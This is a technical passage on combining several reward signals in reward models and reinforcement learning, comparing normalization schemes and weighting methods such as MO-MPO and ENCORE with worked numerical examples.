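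A broad normalization still needs a list of options to average over. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend fixing the probabilities of the options in advance, so that the units don't shift as the decision-maker learns and acts. For reward models, the closest equivalent is to compute the units once on a fixed set of prompts and responses from the starting policy, rather than on samples from the policy being trained.

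### How an irrelevant response reverses a choice

The main objection to units set by the sampled responses is that a response nobody would choose can change which of two others ranks higher. For example, under two equally weighted rewards, response a scores 3 and 1, b scores 1 and 2, and c scores 0 and 0. A fourth response, d, then joins the sample with scores of −9 and 0, which are worse than those of a and b on both rewards.

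| Method | a and b, without d | a and b, with d |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | **4**, 3 | **4**, 3 |
| Each reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | **1.50**, 1.33 | 1.50, **1.83** |
| Each reward standardized | **1.34**, 0.96 | 1.22, **2.00** |

Because d scores low on the first reward, that reward has a larger range and standard deviation. Dividing by either one shrinks a's lead over b on the first reward, while b's lead over a on the second hardly changes. GRPO on the raw sum avoids this problem because it divides both rewards by the same number.

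In general, if a leads b by $\Delta_1$ on the first reward and trails by $\Delta_2$ on the second, standardizing with equal weights favours a when

$$\frac{\Delta_1}{\Delta_2} > \frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

The ratio on the right is the group's implied exchange rate. In the example, it rises from 1.5 to 5.6 when d is added, and the ratio of the gaps is 2. The exchange rate also varies with ordinary sampling. For two unrelated rewards with Gaussian scores, $s_1/s_2$ has a standard error of about 38% in groups of eight and 13% in groups of 64. Any pair of responses whose gap ratio falls within that spread can change order from one group to the next.

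Duplicate responses can also affect the result. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists indifference to cloned options as one criterion for judging normalizations. Rescaling by the range meets it, since copies do not change the extremes, but standardizing does not. If the group is a, b and c, then a wins, but if the policy samples a four times and b and c once each, b gets a higher standardized sum than a. Training can therefore come to favour b because the policy has learned to produce response a more often, although neither response has changed.

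Some use of other responses is unavoidable and isn't always a fault. Roberts points out that even a sum of utilities relies on other options to establish the unit, because knowing only which of two gains is larger may not show whether two small losses outweigh one larger gain. He contrasts this with rules that set a unit by guesswork, such as scoring each person's options 0, 1, 2 and so on from worst to best. Fitting a temperature on held-out comparisons is like using other options to establish the unit in a sum of utilities, since it measures a unit that exists. Standardizing a sampled group is closer to setting one by guesswork. Fixed units from a reference set would prevent the reversal above, though a different reference set would still give a different exchange rate.

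### Limits on policy change instead of weights

Some methods do not put weights on rewards at all. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, introduce MO-MPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for robots in which the developer limits how far each objective may move the policy. Each round has three steps:

1. For each objective $k$, estimate $Q_k(s,a)$, the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
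2. For each objective, find the action distribution $q_k$ that most improves $Q_k$ while its average KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ stays below a limit $\epsilon_k$.
3. Train a single new policy to imitate all the distributions $q_k$ together, with a further limit on the total change.

The solution to the second step is

$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right),$$

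where the algorithm computes $\eta_k$ from $\epsilon_k$. Offsets cancel when the probabilities are normalized. If a reward becomes 20 times as large, so does $\eta_k$, and $q_k$ stays the same.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on a choice between three actions with two rewards. With balanced rewards, MO-MPO and a weighted-sum version learned similar policies, whether the preferences were equal, favoured the first objective, or favoured the second. Multiplying the first reward by 20 did not change MO-MPO's choices, but the weighted-sum version then chose the best action for the first objective even when that objective had a weight of 0.1 and the second had 0.9.

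They also trained a simulated humanoid to run while using little energy. When they multiplied the energy penalty by 10, policies trained on the weighted sum no longer ran well, but MO-MPO still found policies that did. MO-MPO had no advantage on two tasks whose objectives did not conflict. The methods performed similarly on a task with a robot hand. On imitating recorded human motion, the weighted sum covered a larger set of trade-offs, though partly through policies that over- or under-prioritized one objective.

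For small limits, one can work out which weights $\epsilon_k$ corresponds to. The KL divergence of $q_k$ from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is then about $s_k^2/(2\eta_k^2)$, where $s_k^2$ is the variance of $Q_k$ within a state, averaged over states. Setting this equal to $\epsilon_k$ gives

$$\frac{Q_k - \bar Q_k}{\eta_k} \approx \sqrt{2\epsilon_k}\;\frac{Q_k - \bar Q_k}{s_k},$$

with $\bar Q_k$ for the average in that state. So MO-MPO behaves approximately like dividing each reward by one standard deviation and weighting it by $\sqrt{\epsilon_k}$. Limits of 0.01 and 0.002, a ratio of 5, correspond to weights in a ratio of about 2.2. These are shares of influence, although Abdolmaleki and colleagues call them preferences.

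Because the limit applies to the average over states, the spread can differ from state to state. In a language model, most of the limit for harmlessness could go to dangerous requests and little to soup recipes. But the unit still depends on the current policy. If all responses to all prompts became harmless, $\eta_k$ would shrink until the remaining differences in score, mostly errors in the reward model, used up the limit.

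### Weights from rules and from data

Recent work on language models tends to compute the weights instead of asking developers to state them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, combine ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding discrimination. A language model rates every response on every rule from 0 to 1, and rule $k$ gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{-H_k/\tau},$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of its ratings, which is highest when all ratings are equally common, and $\tau$ is set to 2. A rule whose entropy is higher by 1 gets 39% less weight. Li and colleagues chose this formula because rules with high entropy agreed less often with human preferences. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. They report that the resulting reward model did better on the safety tasks of RewardBench than one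 with equal weights.

These weights estimate how reliable a rule is, which is a fourth meaning. A rule against helping with weapons could be the most important of the ten and still get a low weight if the judge's ratings on it are spread out. Entropy is also an imperfect guide to reliability, because a rule on which every response gets the same rating has zero entropy and gets the highest weight, even though it doesn't distinguish between responses. Multiplying a rule's ratings by 10 leaves their entropy unchanged, so entropy doesn't correct for scale, and the method depends on all the rules sharing the range from 0 to 1.

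Li and colleagues review alternative ways to set the weights. Some developers search for the weights that score best on a benchmark, which risks overfitting the reward model to that benchmark. Others train a gating network, a small network that sets the weights separately for each input, but this requires extra data and makes the weights harder to interpret.

Learning the weights from people's overall choices comes closest to measuring an exchange rate. If raters say which of two responses is better overall, a developer can fit a Bradley–Terry model in which the combined score is $\sum_i w_i r_i$. Offsets cancel in each comparison, and if one reward's scores double, its fitted weight halves. However, the fitted weights also depend on how reliable each reward is. Suppose two qualities matter equally to raters, but half of the variance in the second reward is error. Its fitted weight will be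 roughly half as large as the first's. That weight is right for predicting the raters' choices, but it understates how much they care about the second quality.
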